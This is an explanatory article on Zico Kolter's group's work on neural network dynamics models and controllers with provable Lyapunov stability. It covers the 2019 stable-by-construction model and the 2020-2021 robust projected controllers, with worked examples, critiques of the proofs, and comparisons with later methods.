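# Zico Kolter's work on provably stable and robust neural network controllers

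## Stability, Lyapunov functions and learned controllers before 2019

Zico Kolter heads the Machine Learning Department at Carnegie Mellon University and, by his own account, chairs the safety and security committee of OpenAI's board of directors. For several years he and his students worked on how to have a neural network control a physical system well and also prove that the system will settle down, a problem that spans machine learning and control engineering.

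A controller reads the state of a machine many times a second and decides what to do next, such as how much torque to apply to a joint. Robust control, a field several decades old, designs controllers with guarantees that hold under every disturbance within a stated bound. Donti, Roderick and colleagues (2020), in *Enforcing Robust Control Guarantees Within Neural Network Policies*, point out that the proofs often require a simple controller, typically a linear one, which may perform poorly in ordinary conditions. Deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network controller by trial and error, achieves excellent results on many control tasks but provides no proof of stability during or after training. Kolter's group developed a neural network model of dynamics that is stable by construction in 2019, and neural network controllers that keep a robust controller's guarantee in 2020–2021.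 Both use nineteenth-century mathematics and one short formula.

### States, dynamics and stability

The state of a system is the list of numbers, such as positions and speeds, that describes it at one moment. A pendulum's state is its angle and angular velocity. The dynamics give the state's rate of change, written ẋ = f(x) for a system left to itself and ẋ = f(x, u) for a system with a control action u. Under a fixed controller u = π(x), the action depends only on the state, so the second form reduces to the first and the theory of systems left to themselves also applies to controlled systems.

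An equilibrium is a state at which the system stays if undisturbed, and by convention the coordinates place it at zero. Exponential stability means that the state approaches the equilibrium at least as fast as a decaying exponential:

‖x(t)‖ ≤ m ‖x(0)‖ e^(−rt)

Here ‖x‖ is the distance from the equilibrium, and m and r are positive constants. The factor m lets the state move away a little before it comes back. If the bound holds from every starting state, the stability is global. Many real systems have only a region of attraction, the set of starting states from which the system converges to the equilibrium. A pendulum balanced upright by a weak motor has a small one, because past a certain angle the motor cannot stop the fall.

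### Lyapunov's test

To check that bound directly one would have to solve the differential equation from every starting state, which for most nonlinear systems nobody can do. Aleksandr Lyapunov found a way around this in about 1890. A Lyapunov function V is an energy-like function that is zero at the equilibrium, positive elsewhere, and falls along every trajectory. By the chain rule, V changes at the rate ∇V(x)·f(x), where ∇V is the gradient, the vector that points in the direction of steepest increase. That rate depends only on the present state, so one can test it without computing a single trajectory. The decrease condition asks for a little more than a fall:

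∇V(x)·f(x) ≤ −αV(x), for every x and some fixed α > 0

Integrating this over time gives V(x(t)) ≤ V(x(0)) e^(−αt). If V also lies between two multiples of the squared distance, c₁‖x‖² ≤ V(x) ≤ c₂‖x‖², then ‖x(t)‖ ≤ √(c₂/c₁) ‖x(0)‖ e^(−αt/2), which is exponential stability. The distance shrinks at half the rate of V because V grows like the square of the distance.

Take a weight on a spring with friction, with position p and velocity v, where ṗ = v and v̇ = −p − v. The natural candidate for V is the mechanical energy, ½(p² + v²). It changes at the rate −v², which is zero whenever the weight pauses at the end of a swing, so no positive α satisfies the condition. A slightly tilted function works:

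V = 3p² + 2pv + 2v²

V changes at a rate of −2(p² + v²). Since V always lies between 1.38 and 3.62 times p² + v², it falls everywhere at a rate of at least 0.55V. If the weight is released from rest at p = 1, V starts at 3 and must be below 0.012 after ten units of time, which puts the state within 0.1 of the equilibrium. The exact solution decays at rate 0.5, while the bound from V guarantees only about 0.28. Lyapunov's test generally gives valid bounds that are seldom tight.

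### Linear matrix inequalities

For a linear system ẋ = Ax there is a mechanical way to find such a function. Write V(x) = xᵀPx with P a symmetric matrix. The decrease condition then becomes

AᵀP + PA + αP ⪯ 0

where "⪯ 0" means that the matrix M on the left satisfies xᵀMx ≤ 0 for every vector x. This is a linear matrix inequality, a convex constraint on matrices in which the unknown entries appear only to the first power. Convexity means here that the average of two solutions is again a solution, and it lets numerical solvers find an answer reliably. Boyd, El Ghaoui and colleagues (1994), in *Linear Matrix Inequalities in System and Control Theory*, trace the first such inequality to Lyapunov, who showed that a linear system is stable exactly when a suitable positive definite P exists. The efficient solvers came much later, in the late 1980s.

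The method also designs controllers. With dynamics ẋ = Ax + Bu and a linear controller u = Kx, the unknowns K and P multiply each other and the condition is no longer convex. Boyd and colleagues remove the product by a change of variables: they work with Q = P⁻¹ and Y = KQ, and obtain

AQ + QAᵀ + BY + YᵀBᵀ < 0

which is linear in both unknowns. The engineer then recovers the controller as K = YQ⁻¹, so one computation yields a stabilizing controller together with its Lyapunov function. Versions of the same inequality cover bounded disturbances, and they are the source of many of robust control's guarantees. They also show where the linearity comes from, since the substitution depends on u = Kx.

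When the dynamics are learned, A is also unknown and has to be fitted to data. Manek and Kolter (2020) stress in *Learning Stable Deep Dynamics Models*, first presented in 2019, that even the linear version of this problem is not convex. The constraint is convex in A for a fixed P and in P for a fixed A, but not in the two together. For example, the matrix with rows (−1, 4) and (0, −1) is stable, and so is the matrix with rows (−1, 0) and (4, −1). Their average, with rows (−1, 2) and (2, −1), has an eigenvalue of +1, so the averaged system is unstable. Substituting Y = PA would make the stability constraint linear, but the model's prediction would then be P⁻¹Yx, and the usual squared fitting error would no longer be convex. Researchers had therefore adjusted A and P in turn, or used heuristics to project a fitted A approximately onto the set of stable matrices.

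### Nonlinear systems and penalties at sampled states

With nonlinear dynamics, V may need almost any shape, and the inequality has to hold at infinitely many states. A stable system has some Lyapunov function, but the theory gives no general way to find it. Manek and Kolter call the search "often more an art than a science". Sum-of-squares programming is a systematic method for polynomial dynamics. It restricts V to polynomials that are sums of squares, which turns the search back into a linear matrix inequality, but it takes a lot of computation and scales badly with the number of state variables. A quadratic V takes less computation, but its level sets are ellipsoids, and a region of attraction rarely has that shape.

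By 2018 several groups were using neural networks to represent V. Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause (2018), in *The Lyapunov Neural Network*, took a simulated upright pendulum with a limit on the motor's torque and a controller fixed in advance, and tried to certify as much of its region of attraction as possible. They set V(x) = φ(x)·φ(x), where φ is a neural network whose weight matrices have a special form, so that φ(x) is zero only at x = 0. Positivity therefore holds for any weights. The decrease does not, and for that they used a penalty. At randomly sampled states from which, according to simulation, the pendulum was safe, the training loss included a term proportional to

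1000 × max(0, ΔV(x))

with ΔV the change in V over one time step of 0.01 seconds. The large factor was there because the decrease tended to fail near the equilibrium, where V flattens out.

A penalty of this kind can reach zero at every sampled state while V still rises somewhere between them, and one such pocket is enough to divert a trajectory. Richards and colleagues acknowledge that their objective penalizes violations without excluding them. So after each round of training they checked the condition again on a grid of states, with a margin: ΔV had to be below −Lτ at each grid point, where L limits how fast ΔV can vary and τ measures the spacing of the grid. If that holds, ΔV is negative between the points as well. The region they certified grew to cover most of the true region of attraction, more than either a quadratic V or a sixth-degree sum-of-squares polynomial could cover. (The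 polynomial was at a disadvantage, since the sum-of-squares method could not take the torque limit into account.)

Manek and Kolter argue that the loss penalty used in this line of work encourages stability on a small set of training points but ensures little about unseen states. That criticism is less fair when applied to Richards and colleagues' full method, which uses a grid check to prove stability. However, the grid quickly becomes too large as state variables are added. At a hundred points per axis, a pendulum with two state variables needs ten thousand points, and a system with eight needs 10¹⁶. Training is also not guaranteed to enlarge the certified region, which can even shrink from one round to the next.

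In *Control-Oriented System Identification*, a later survey, Sivaranjani, Shi and colleagues (2025) describe three ways to give a learned model such a property: encourage it through the loss, impose it as a hard constraint during training, or choose a model structure that guarantees it for any weights. Richards and colleagues used the model's structure to guarantee that the Lyapunov function was positive, but only encouraged its decrease through the loss. Kolter's group wanted the structure to guarantee both, and already had most of the components needed to do this.

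### Two tools from 2017

At a machine learning conference in 2017 the group published two network designs, neither of them about stability. The earlier of the two is the input-convex neural network, which Amos, Xu and Kolter (2016), in *Input Convex Neural Networks*, define as a network whose weights are restricted so that its output is a convex function of its input. Each layer computes

zᵢ₊₁ = g(Uᵢzᵢ + Wᵢx + bᵢ)

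from the previous layer zᵢ and the original input x. The restriction is that the entries of Uᵢ are non-negative and that g is convex and never decreases, which is true of the common ReLU function, ReLU(s) = max(0, s). The proof goes layer by layer. The first layer applies g to a linear function of x plus a constant, so it is convex in x. Sums of convex functions with non-negative weights are convex, adding a linear term in x changes nothing, and a convex non-decreasing g preserves convexity. The weights Wᵢ, which carry the input straight to the deeper layers, may have any sign, and they restore some of the flexibility that the restriction on Uᵢ takes away.

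The network is convex only in its input, and training the weights remains a non-convex problem. Amos and colleagues wanted this convexity so that a program could efficiently minimize the network's output over its input, for example to choose the best action in reinforcement learning or to fill in missing parts of an image. The title of *Input convex neural networks as surrogates in mathematical optimisation* (2026) indicates that others still use the design for that purpose. Convexity matters for stability because a convex function has no local minimum apart from its global one. Its graph is shaped like a bowl, possibly an irregular one, as a Lyapunov function's should be.

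The other design is *OptNet* (Amos and Kolter, 2017), an early differentiable optimization layer, which is a network layer that outputs the solution of an optimization problem and lets training gradients pass through it. OptNet uses quadratic programs, which minimize ½zᵀQz + qᵀz over z subject to Az = b and Gz ≤ h. Earlier layers may supply any of the matrices and vectors, so training requires knowing how the solution changes when they change. Amos and Kolter differentiated the equations that hold at the optimum, the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, to get a system of linear equations for the gradients. Their solver already factors essentially the same matrix to find the solution, so the gradients take almost no extra computation. On batches of small problems, the solver ran over 100 times faster than the commercial solvers Gurobi and CPLEX. A network with an OptNet layer learned to solve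 4×4 Sudoku only from examples of puzzles and solutions, without being given the rules.

### Projecting onto a halfspace

Projection means replacing a point by the nearest point of an allowed set, and when linear inequalities describe the set, projection is a quadratic program of the OptNet kind. With a single inequality one can solve it by hand. Given a vector y, the task is to minimize ½‖z − y‖² over all z in the halfspace aᵀz ≤ b, where a is not zero. The KKT conditions introduce a multiplier λ ≥ 0 and require

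z − y + λa = 0 and λ(aᵀz − b) = 0

along with aᵀz ≤ b. If y already satisfies the inequality, then λ = 0 and z = y. Otherwise λ must be positive, so the second equation puts z on the boundary, aᵀz = b. Multiplying the first equation by aᵀ then gives λ = (aᵀy − b)/‖a‖². Since aᵀy − b is positive in exactly the case that needs a correction, one ReLU covers both cases:

z = y − a · ReLU(aᵀy − b) / ‖a‖²

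The decrease condition fits this form because, at a fixed state x, it is a single linear inequality on the velocity ẋ, with a = ∇V(x) and b = −αV(x). When an unconstrained neural network, called the nominal network, outputs a velocity y, the formula returns the velocity closest to y that makes V fall fast enough. Ordinary training can pass gradients through the formula without a solver.

For the spring, let α = 0.5 and suppose that at p = 1, v = 0 the nominal network outputs (ṗ, v̇) = (0, 1), an acceleration away from the equilibrium. At this point V = 3 and ∇V = (6, 2), so V would rise at a rate of 2, but the condition requires it to fall at a rate of at least 1.5. The projection corrects this excess of 3.5 by subtracting (3.5/‖∇V‖²)∇V = (3.5/40)∇V from the output. The result is (−0.525, 0.825), along which V falls at a rate of exactly 1.5. But the position now changes while the speed v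 is zero, which is impossible because ṗ must equal v. The projection enforces only the decrease condition, so the network must learn any other physical law from training.

The formula also divides by zero wherever ∇V(x) = 0. This is unavoidable at the equilibrium, but harmless if the system stays there. Anywhere else, it would leave the dynamics undefined, so ∇V must be nonzero everywhere except at the equilibrium. A convex network helps meet this requirement.

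## 2019: a neural network model of dynamics that is stable by construction

Manek and Kolter train the model of the dynamics together with a Lyapunov function V, and at every state they correct the model's output so that V falls fast enough. The decrease condition therefore holds for any weights, including the random ones at the start of training, so they do not need to search for a Lyapunov function that fits the finished model or check the condition afterwards.

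The halfspace formula combines the nominal network f̂ with a second network that computes V:

f(x) = f̂(x) − ∇V(x) · ReLU(∇V(x)·f̂(x) + αV(x)) / ‖∇V(x)‖²

For example, if V = x₁² + x₂² and α = 1, then at the state (1, 0), V = 1 and ∇V = (2, 0). With a nominal output of (1, 1), V would rise at a rate of 2, but it has to fall at a rate of at least 1. The ReLU returns the excess, 2 + 1 = 3, and the formula subtracts (3/4)·(2, 0) = (1.5, 0), so the projected output is (−0.5, 1). The second component, which runs along the level curve of V, is unchanged, so the model can still circle the equilibrium as fast as the data require. If the nominal output were (−2, 1), V would already fall at a rate of 4 and the formula would change nothing.

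Training compares the projected velocity f(x) with measured velocities, and the gradients reach both networks. It can therefore reduce the error by improving the nominal output or by changing the shape of V so that accurate outputs need less correction.

### The design of V

To get a gradient that vanishes only at the equilibrium, Manek and Kolter build V from an input-convex neural network g:

V(x) = σ(g(x) − g(0)) + ε‖x‖²

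V needs its minimum at zero, but the lowest point of g can be anywhere. Removing the network's bias terms would fix that point at zero but severely limit the functions that g can represent. Finding the minimum and shifting it to zero would require an optimization during training. Subtracting g(0) instead takes almost no computation. Wherever g(x) is below g(0), σ returns zero and the small quadratic term keeps V positive, so the minimum of V is still at zero.

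The function σ is a smoothed ReLU that equals 0 for s ≤ 0, s²/(2d) for s between 0 and d, and s − d/2 for larger s. Its slope rises gradually from 0 to 1, which gives V a continuous gradient. Softplus, the usual smooth substitute for the ReLU, is unsuitable because it does not equal 0 at s = 0.

Theorem 1 of the paper states that the resulting dynamics are globally exponentially stable for any networks with bounded weights. The proof starts from the two quadratic bounds on V. The lower bound, V(x) ≥ ε‖x‖², holds because σ is never negative. For the upper bound, bounded weights limit the slope of g to some constant L, so g(x) − g(0) ≤ L‖x‖. Since σ(s) ≤ s²/(2d) for positive s, V(x) ≤ M‖x‖² with M = L²/(2d) + ε.

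The gradient needs its own argument. V is a convex function plus ε‖x‖², so its graph lies above each of its tangent planes by at least ε times the squared distance from the point of contact. Comparing the tangent plane at x with V(0) = 0 gives

∇V(x)·x ≥ V(x) + ε‖x‖² ≥ 2ε‖x‖²

Hence ‖∇V(x)‖ ≥ 2ε‖x‖, so the formula never divides by zero away from the equilibrium. The projection then enforces the decrease condition, and exponential stability follows as before, with constant m = √(M/ε). The paper omits the square root, which gives a looser but still valid bound. With M = 1 and ε = 0.01, the theorem still allows the state to move out to ten times its starting distance before it decays.

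### A gap in the theorem

A convex V has convex level sets, which many stable systems do not respect. Manek and Kolter therefore offer an optional warp, in which the state first passes through a differentiable, invertible function F:

V(x) = σ(g(F(x)) − g(F(0))) + ε‖x‖²

Manek and Kolter argue that an invertible F turns the convex level sets of g into connected regions, so g(F(x)) has no spurious local minima. They state that Theorem 1 covers this version too, but their argument addresses only the first term of the Lyapunov function. The quadratic term depends on x rather than F(x), so the gradients of the two terms can cancel.

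For example, let F(x) = (x₁, x₂ + 7x₁ − 4x₁²), which is invertible, and let g return the second coordinate, which is a convex function. With ε = ½ and d = 1,

V(x) = σ(x₂ + 7x₁ − 4x₁²) + ½‖x‖²

At the state (1, −1), the argument of σ is 2, where σ has slope 1. The first term contributes (−1, 1) to the gradient and the quadratic term contributes (1, −1). These cancel, so ∇V is zero at this state, where V = 2.5, and the decrease condition becomes 0 ≤ −2.5α, which no velocity can satisfy.

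The theorem therefore holds for the convex V but is false as stated for the warped one. One repair is to write the quadratic term as ε‖F(x) − F(0)‖² and require F's matrix of derivatives to be invertible everywhere. V is then a convex function of F(x), and its gradient with respect to x vanishes only at x = 0. An exponential rate also requires limits on how much F can stretch or squeeze distances.

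### Pendulums and moving pictures

In the first experiment, Manek and Kolter plotted the velocities from an untrained model with two state variables. Both of its networks had random weights and two hidden layers of 100 units each. The nominal velocities formed an arbitrary pattern, but after projection they all led to the equilibrium.

They then trained the model on simulated pendulums with friction, each made of one or more rigid links joined end to end. The state holds an angle and an angular velocity for each link, so eight links give 16 state variables. For a single link, the learned velocities and a long simulated swing closely matched the true ones. For eight links, they compared the model with an unconstrained network over about 1,000 time steps. Both models' errors grew at first, but the stable model's error later shrank while the unconstrained network's kept growing.

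Part of that result follows from the theorem. The real pendulum and the stable model both come to rest at the equilibrium, whatever the model has learned, so the difference between them must eventually vanish. The late decline is therefore stronger evidence that knowing the resting state in advance is useful than that the model accurately predicts the earlier motion.

The last experiment generated video textures, which are clips of continuous, repetitive motion. An autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses and reconstructs data, turned each frame into 320 numbers. The stable model learned how those numbers change from one frame to the next, and all the networks were trained together. Starting from a single frame, the system produced realistic images over long periods. When an unconstrained network replaced the stable model, the numbers quickly diverged and the picture froze. Exponential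 stability also freezes the picture eventually, because the numbers converge to zero, which always decodes to the same image. This makes the model better suited to motion that dies away than to motion that should continue indefinitely.

Four reviewers assessed Manek and Kolter's paper for the machine learning conference NeurIPS. They praised the theory and the originality of the idea but found the experiments limited. One described the test problems as toy domains and saw no baselines. Another noted that the only comparison was with a plain network, and suggested adding simple alternatives, such as clipping the weights, and the earlier penalty methods. In their published reply, Manek and Kolter listed the missing comparisons and small domains as the main concerns. The meta-review called the theoretical contribution very strong and left thorough tests to a follow-up paper.

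One reviewer also asked how the method would handle a pendulum that starts upright. The theorem implies that the model's prediction must be wrong in this case. A pendulum balanced exactly upright is at an unstable equilibrium, so its true velocity is zero, but the model's only equilibrium is the hanging position. Since V is positive at the upright state, the model must predict motion away from it at a speed of at least αV/‖∇V‖, and more training data cannot remove that error.

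### Systems that should not always converge

The same difficulty affects every system with a bounded region of attraction. For example, the system ẋ = −x + x³ converges to zero only from starting points between −1 and 1. At x = 1 the true velocity is zero, and at x = 2 it is 6, away from the equilibrium. A globally stable model must return a negative velocity at both points.

Harting, Johansson and colleagues (2026) give the general argument in *Learning Locally Stable Neural ODEs and Their Regions of Attraction*. True trajectories that start on the boundary of the region of attraction stay on it, so if a level curve of V follows the boundary and the nominal network is accurate, V hardly changes there. The projection then adds an error of about αV/‖∇V‖, which is small only if V is extremely steep.

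Their replacement layer uses the unit vector n = ∇V/‖∇V‖:

f = f̂ − n(n·f̂) − n·ω(1 − V²)

The 2019 formula corrects the nominal velocity only when V would fall too slowly. This one always replaces the velocity's component along the gradient of V with a prescribed one, in which ω is another learned function, positive away from zero. V then falls wherever it is below 1 and rises wherever it is above 1, so the region of attraction is exactly the set of states with V < 1. Harting and colleagues define V as half the squared length of h(x) − h(0), where h is a network that can stretch or squeeze distances only by limited factors. This choice of V allows nonconvex level sets and avoids the cancellation that undermines the 2019 warp.

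They compared the two methods on three systems with two state variables each. Two were versions of the Van der Pol oscillator, run backwards in time so that a closed orbit encloses the region of attraction. On the milder version, the mean relative error of predicted trajectories was 0.018 for the new method and 0.603 for the 2019 method. On the stiffer version the medians were 0.078 and 0.653, but the means were much closer, at 0.524 and 0.571, because the new method did far worse on some trajectories than on most.

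Forcing convergence can reduce accuracy on some systems, but it helped the older method on the third, a model of two connected power generators. The older method's median error was 0.002, against 0.014 for the newer one, and its mean error was 0.075 against 0.162. Harting and colleagues explain that a small change to this system's velocities makes it globally stable, so assuming global stability loses little accuracy and makes the learning problem easier.

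### The projection near the equilibrium

The formula also has a fault at the equilibrium, where it divides by the squared norm of a gradient that goes to zero. Suppose V = ‖x‖² and the nominal output is (1, 0) at every state. At (−s, 0), with s small and positive, this velocity points towards the equilibrium and V falls fast enough, so the projection leaves it unchanged. At (s, 0) the same nominal output points away from the equilibrium and the projected velocity is (−αs/2, 0), so the velocity jumps from 1 to nearly 0 across the equilibrium.

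Harting and colleagues conclude that the projected dynamics are not locally Lipschitz, meaning that no finite constant limits how much the velocity changes relative to the distance between nearby states. Local Lipschitz continuity is the standard guarantee that a differential equation has exactly one solution from each starting state. In a computer simulation, a state arriving from the left would overshoot zero by up to the distance it travels in one time step, then move slowly back.

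But their conclusion is too broad, because the jump depends on the nominal velocity at zero. In *Data-Driven Control with Inherent Lyapunov Stability*, Min, Richards and Azizan (2023) subtract a constant from the nominal network so that the model's velocity at the equilibrium is zero. If the nominal velocity shrinks in proportion to the distance from zero, then in the example with V = ‖x‖² the correction does too, and the jump disappears. The 2019 paper does not impose this condition, although doing so would take one line of code.

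### Cycles, time steps and noise

Some systems settle into a repeating motion instead of a resting state. In *Learning Dynamics Models with Stable Invariant Sets*, Takeishi and Kawahara (2020) replace the single equilibrium with a set such as a circle. V measures how far the state is from the nearest point of the set, and an extra correction keeps trajectories from leaving the set once they reach it. Because the true cycle is rarely a circle, an invertible network learns to deform one into the other.

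They tested this on a simulated fluid flowing past a cylinder, which sheds a regular train of vortices. The training data ended before the regular pattern was complete. Their model still predicted a plausible oscillation, slightly out of phase, while an unconstrained network and a model close to Manek and Kolter's failed to reproduce it. The proof is flawed because its last step, as printed, applies the inverse network directly to a velocity, where the chain rule requires the derivative of that network. The guarantee therefore holds in the deformed coordinates but does not automatically carry over to the original ones.

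Data are usually a sequence of separate measurements, and a model that predicts the next state directly needs a different correction. With V = x² and velocity −3x, V falls in continuous time, but one step of length 1 takes x to −2x and quadruples V. In *Almost Surely Stable Deep Dynamics*, Lawrence, Forbes and colleagues (2021) require V at the next state to be at most βV(x), with β below 1. If the nominal prediction y violates this, they multiply it by γ = βV(x)/V(y). If V is convex and V(0) = 0, then V(γy) ≤ γV(y) = βV(x).

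For a nonconvex V, Lawrence and colleagues find the factor numerically. In one test with two state variables, this version followed the true trajectories more closely than the two convex ones, which is some evidence that convexity restricts the model in practice. For random dynamics, they apply the correction to the predicted mean and make the predicted spread shrink along with V. Their theorem guarantees that the expected squared distance from the equilibrium stays small for starting states near it, which is weaker than guaranteeing that almost every path converges.

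### Stable models and real systems

A stable model does not make the real system stable. If the true dynamics are ẋ = x, every trajectory except the one at zero diverges. With V = x², the decrease condition forces the model's velocity to be at most −αx/2 for positive x, so the best available fit is ẋ = −αx/2. This model is provably stable, but it predicts that trajectories approach zero when they actually move away from it. Even with Harting and colleagues' layer, which gives the model's region of attraction exactly, that region can differ from the real one. On the power system, about 3% of the tested states inside the learned region did not converge.

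The gap matters more when the model is used to design a controller. The 2019 projection, if applied directly to dynamics with a control action, would make the model stable under every action, even a harmful one. In *Learning Stabilizable Deep Dynamics Models* (2022), Kashima, Yoshiuchi and Kawano adapted the method to systems in which the action enters linearly, through a known matrix. Min and colleagues dropped that restriction by training a controller u\*(x) along with the model and V. They imposed the decrease condition only for the action u\*(x), so the model can still predict instability under other actions. In simulation, the learned controllers stabilized a Van der Pol oscillator, an upright pendulum and a bicycle following a circular path.

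They also prove when success on the model carries over to the real system. Let e be the largest model error on the training data, and δ the largest distance from any state, paired with the controller's action there, to the nearest training sample. If

(L + L\*)δ + e < αεr²/M

then every real trajectory reaches the ball of radius r around the equilibrium. L and L\* limit how quickly the real and learned velocities vary, and M is the steepest slope of V outside the ball. The conclusion is weaker than exponential stability, and the condition requires a bound on the real system that the data alone cannot supply.

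The condition is also very demanding. For the upright pendulum, Min and colleagues drew 100,000 samples, but the range of states and torques was so wide that gaps of more than 0.1 remain between them. The real angular acceleration changes by about 27 per unit of torque, so Lδ alone exceeds 2.6. For r = 0.1 and the larger of their two values of α, the right-hand side is 0.025/M, and the slope of the quadratic term alone reaches 5.7 at the corners of the range. The experiment therefore misses the condition by a factor of more than a hundred, and the evidence that the controller works comes from the simulations.

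Manek and Kolter state that their guarantee applies to a simpler setting than control, because the whole dynamics are learned and can be forced to be stable. With a physical machine, an engineer can adjust only the control action.

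## 2020–2021: neural network controllers that keep a robust controller's guarantee

The halfspace formula can correct a control action just as it corrects a velocity, provided that at every state some action satisfies the decrease condition. If V is badly chosen, some states have no such action. Suppose a cart has position p, velocity v, and acceleration equal to the applied force u. If V = p² + v², then V changes at the rate 2v(p + u). When the cart is at rest away from p = 0, this rate is zero whatever the force, so no controller can make V decrease.

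Donti and colleagues therefore take V from robust control. They compute a linear controller together with a quadratic V that proves its stability, then keep V and replace the controller with a neural network. The network may use any action that makes V fall fast enough, and the linear controller's action always meets this condition.

### The safe action set

They write the dynamics as

ẋ = Ax + Bu + Gw, with ‖w‖ ≤ ‖Cx + Du‖

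The engineer knows the matrices. The disturbance w represents everything else, including errors in the model, and may depend on the state and the action in any way that respects the bound. Because the bound shrinks to zero with x and u, it suits modelling errors that vanish at the equilibrium but not gusts of wind, which can push a system that is already at rest.

The next step is to find a linear controller u = Kx and a function V = xᵀPx that satisfy the decrease condition for every allowed w. A standard technique called the S-procedure turns this into a single inequality. With V̇ for the rate of change of V, it looks for a number λ ≥ 0 such that

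V̇ + αV + λ(‖(C + DK)x‖² − ‖w‖²) ≤ 0 for all x and w

For an allowed disturbance the bracket is never negative, so V̇ + αV cannot be positive. The left side is quadratic in x and w, which makes this a condition on a matrix. Substituting S = P⁻¹, Y = KS and μ = 1/λ gives a linear matrix inequality whose left side has four blocks:

- top left: AS + SAᵀ + BY + YᵀBᵀ + αS + μGGᵀ
- top right: SCᵀ + YᵀDᵀ
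- bottom left: CS + DY
- bottom right: −μI

Removing μGGᵀ and the other three blocks leaves the earlier inequality for a stabilizing linear controller, plus a term αS that sets the rate. Donti and colleagues choose the solution that minimizes a quadratic cost on states and actions, which gives the robust linear-quadratic regulator, or robust LQR.

Now fix a state x and let the action be anything. V changes at the rate 2xᵀP(Ax + Bu + Gw), and the worst disturbance points along GᵀPx with the greatest allowed length. The safe action set therefore contains every u for which

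2xᵀP(Ax + Bu) + 2‖GᵀPx‖ ‖Cx + Du‖ ≤ −αxᵀPx

The left side is a linear function of u plus a multiple of a norm, so the set is convex. The set contains Kx because the matrix inequality ensures that Kx makes V fall fast enough under every allowed w. The projection therefore always exists and is unique. The projected controller satisfies the decrease condition at every state, whatever the network's weights, both during and after training. It does so with the same V and α as the linear controller.

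For example, let ẋ = x + u + w with |w| ≤ 0.5|x|, V = x² and α = 1. At x = 1 the worst disturbance is 0.5, so V̇ can be as high as 2(1.5 + u). Safety requires this to be at most −1, so u must be at most −2. If the nominal network outputs −1, the projection replaces it with −2, but it leaves an output of −3 unchanged. The linear controller u = −2x lies on the boundary of the safe set at every nonzero state.

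### Computing the projection

When D = 0, the bound on the disturbance does not depend on the action, so the condition is a single linear inequality in u. The halfspace formula then gives the projection with one ReLU. The formula divides by the squared length of 2BᵀPx, which can approach zero, but the correction is never larger than the distance from the action to Kx, because Kx is in the safe set.

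A nonzero D covers cases such as a motor of uncertain strength. If the bound in the example becomes |w| ≤ 0.5|u|, the disturbance can cancel up to half of any braking action, and the safe actions at x = 1 become u ≤ −3. With several actions, the boundary of the safe set is usually curved and the projection has no general closed form. Donti and colleagues wrote an iterative solver for this case and differentiated the equations that hold at its solution, much as OptNet does.

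They derive two other versions. In the polytopic version, A and B may vary freely over time as long as they remain weighted averages of a list of known pairs. Since V̇ is linear in A and B, checking each listed pair is enough, and the projection is a quadratic program. The H-infinity version allows disturbances that do not shrink with the state but have finite total energy. It guarantees exponential stability only when there is no disturbance; otherwise, it limits the accumulated cost to γ² times the disturbance's energy, plus a constant that depends on the starting state.

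### Five simulated systems

The main experiments used five systems. Two had random matrices, five state variables and three actions, one with D = 0 and the other with D ≠ 0. The other three were a cart balancing a pole, a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, and a microgrid with a battery and solar panels. The nominal controller was Kx plus the output of a neural network. Donti and colleagues trained one version with a planner that knows the true dynamics and differentiates through them, and another with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

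They compared the results with the same networks without projection, with ordinary and robust LQR, and with robust model-predictive control, which solves new matrix inequalities as the state changes. They also compared them with RARL, which trains a network against an adversary but has no stability proof. For the attacks, they trained a separate disturbance for each controller. Every ten time steps, they used gradient updates to maximize the loss over the next 40 steps while keeping the disturbance within the allowed bound.

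The table gives the average loss over 50 episodes, first under ordinary conditions and then under attack. Lower is better.

| System | Robust LQR | RARL | Planner, projected | PPO, projected | Planner, unprojected | PPO, unprojected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, D = 0 | 253 / 1,009 | 27 / unstable | 69 / 1,111 | 33 / 2,321 | 16 / unstable | 21 / unstable |
| Random, D ≠ 0 | 199 / 1,900 | 147 / unstable | 69 / 1,855 | 80 / 1,669 | 15 / unstable | 82 / unstable |
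| Cart-pole | 10.2 / 42.2 | 8.3 / 41.2 | 9.7 / 50.0 | 8.4 / 16.3 | 3.6 / unstable | 7.2 / 172.1 |
| Quadrotor | 13.8 / 64.8 | 12.2 / 63.1 | 11.0 / 25.7 | 8.3 / 26.5 | 2.5 / 545.7 | 7.7 / 137.6 |
| Microgrid | 0.73 / 0.99 | 0.67 / 2.17 | 0.61 / 7.68 | 0.61 / 8.91 | 0.60 / unstable | 0.61 / unstable |

Under ordinary conditions, both projected controllers beat robust LQR on every system, though the planner's gain on the cart-pole was small. They also remained stable under every attack. Enforcing the guarantee by projection barely worsened performance on the microgrid, but it raised the planner's loss on the quadrotor from 2.5 to 11.0.

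The stability guarantee does not ensure low loss. Under attack on the microgrid, the projected controllers' losses were eight to nine times that of robust LQR, and RARL had a lower loss than both, though it has no proof of stability. The decrease condition requires V to fall at a minimum rate but does not limit the size of the action. In the scalar example, an action of −300 at x = 1 is as safe as −3, but its loss would be far higher.

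Projection takes little time when the closed form applies. Running the 50 quadrotor episodes in parallel on a laptop took 1.15 seconds for the projected planner and 0.98 seconds for the unprojected one, while robust model-predictive control took 3,349 seconds. On the cart-pole, which requires the iterative solver, projection raised the planner's time from 0.67 to 10.1 seconds. Projection also slowed training on the random system with D ≠ 0, where PPO took about 19 hours with projection and less than two without. The microgrid's times also resemble those of the solver cases, although its bound has D = 0 and the closed form should apply.

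### From the proof to the simulations

The theorem assumes that the controller adjusts its action continuously. In the simulations, it holds each action for 0.01 to 0.05 seconds, so a large action can overshoot and increase V. In the scalar example without a disturbance, holding the "safe" action −300 for 0.01 seconds takes the state from 1 to about −2 and quadruples V. Donti and colleagues tuned the time step for each system, making it short enough to approximate continuous time but long enough for the unprotected controllers to fail within an episode.

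The jump at the equilibrium in the 2019 model can also occur here. When D = 0, every action satisfies the condition at x = 0, so a network with a nonzero output there pushes the state away from the equilibrium.

For the cart-pole and the quadrotor, the disturbance bound is an estimate. The researchers linearized the true dynamics around the equilibrium, treated the remaining error as w, and fitted C and D so that the bound held on a grid with 50 points per variable. This doesn't prove that the bound holds between the grid points, and they call such bounds "potentially slightly inexact". The cart-pole fit also covers only forces up to 10, but the safe action set has no such limit.

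The bound also has to hold along the whole trajectory. The paper's main text describes a level set of V that contains all the starting states and lies inside the region where the bound applies, which would be enough. The appendix describes a rougher method, in which the experimenters ran ordinary LQR from 50 starting points and drew a box around the states the system reached. The quadrotor started at rest and tilted by at most 0.05 radians (about three degrees).

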